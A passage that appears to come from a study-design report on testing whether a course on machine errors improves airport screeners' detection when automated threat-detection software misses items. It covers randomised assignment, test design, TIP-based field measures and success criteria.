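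A trial should randomly assign officers either to a course that includes machine errors or to ordinary image practice of the same length. Officers log in under their own names, so the airport can separate the groups' results even when members of both work at the same lane. Some officers who take the course will tell colleagues in the other group what they learned, which would narrow the gap between the groups and make the course look less useful than it is.

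All officers should take a test with the software before training, soon afterwards, and again six months later. Each test needs new images, since officers may remember the old ones, and the sets must be equally difficult. The simplest safeguard against uneven difficulty is to vary the order in which officers take the sets. Cormier and Fobes also planned to check that few images were so easy that everyone judged them correctly or so hard that nobody did, because such images can't be used to tell officers apart. Officers should do part of each test without the software, so that evaluators can see whether the course improved their ability to spot weapons or their handling of machine errors.

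Realistic error rates are difficult to reproduce in a test. If the machine misses something in one of every 1,000 images, a test would need 20,000 images to include 20 misses. If the examiner puts 20 misses into a few hundred images, officers soon notice that the software is unreliable and search harder than they would at work. A test away from the checkpoint can therefore measure what officers are able to do when errors are common, but not what they usually do on the job.

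The trial therefore needs field measures as well. If the airport's TIP system can leave one projected item in ten unmarked, officers will see a simulated machine miss in about three of every 1,000 images during normal work. Over six months, each group of 100 officers would see about 3,500 of these misses, enough to detect a difference of about 5 points between the groups. The airport should first check that the simulated alarms are convincing. Cormier and Fobes proposed comparing how often officers reject bags with projected false alarms and bags with real false alarms. A clear difference would suggest that officers can recognise the projections.

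Covert tests would be a useful addition, but there would be too few to settle the result. At the European airport's rate, 200 officers would together face about 126 covert tests in a year, and the machine would miss the test item in only about 13 of them.

Before the trial starts, the researchers should state which result would count as success. A sensible criterion would be that, after six months, the officers' hit rate on threats the machine misses is at least 5 percentage points higher, with no rise in the share of true alarms they dismiss. The researchers should also set limits on how many more harmless bags the trained officers may reject and how much longer they may spend on each image.
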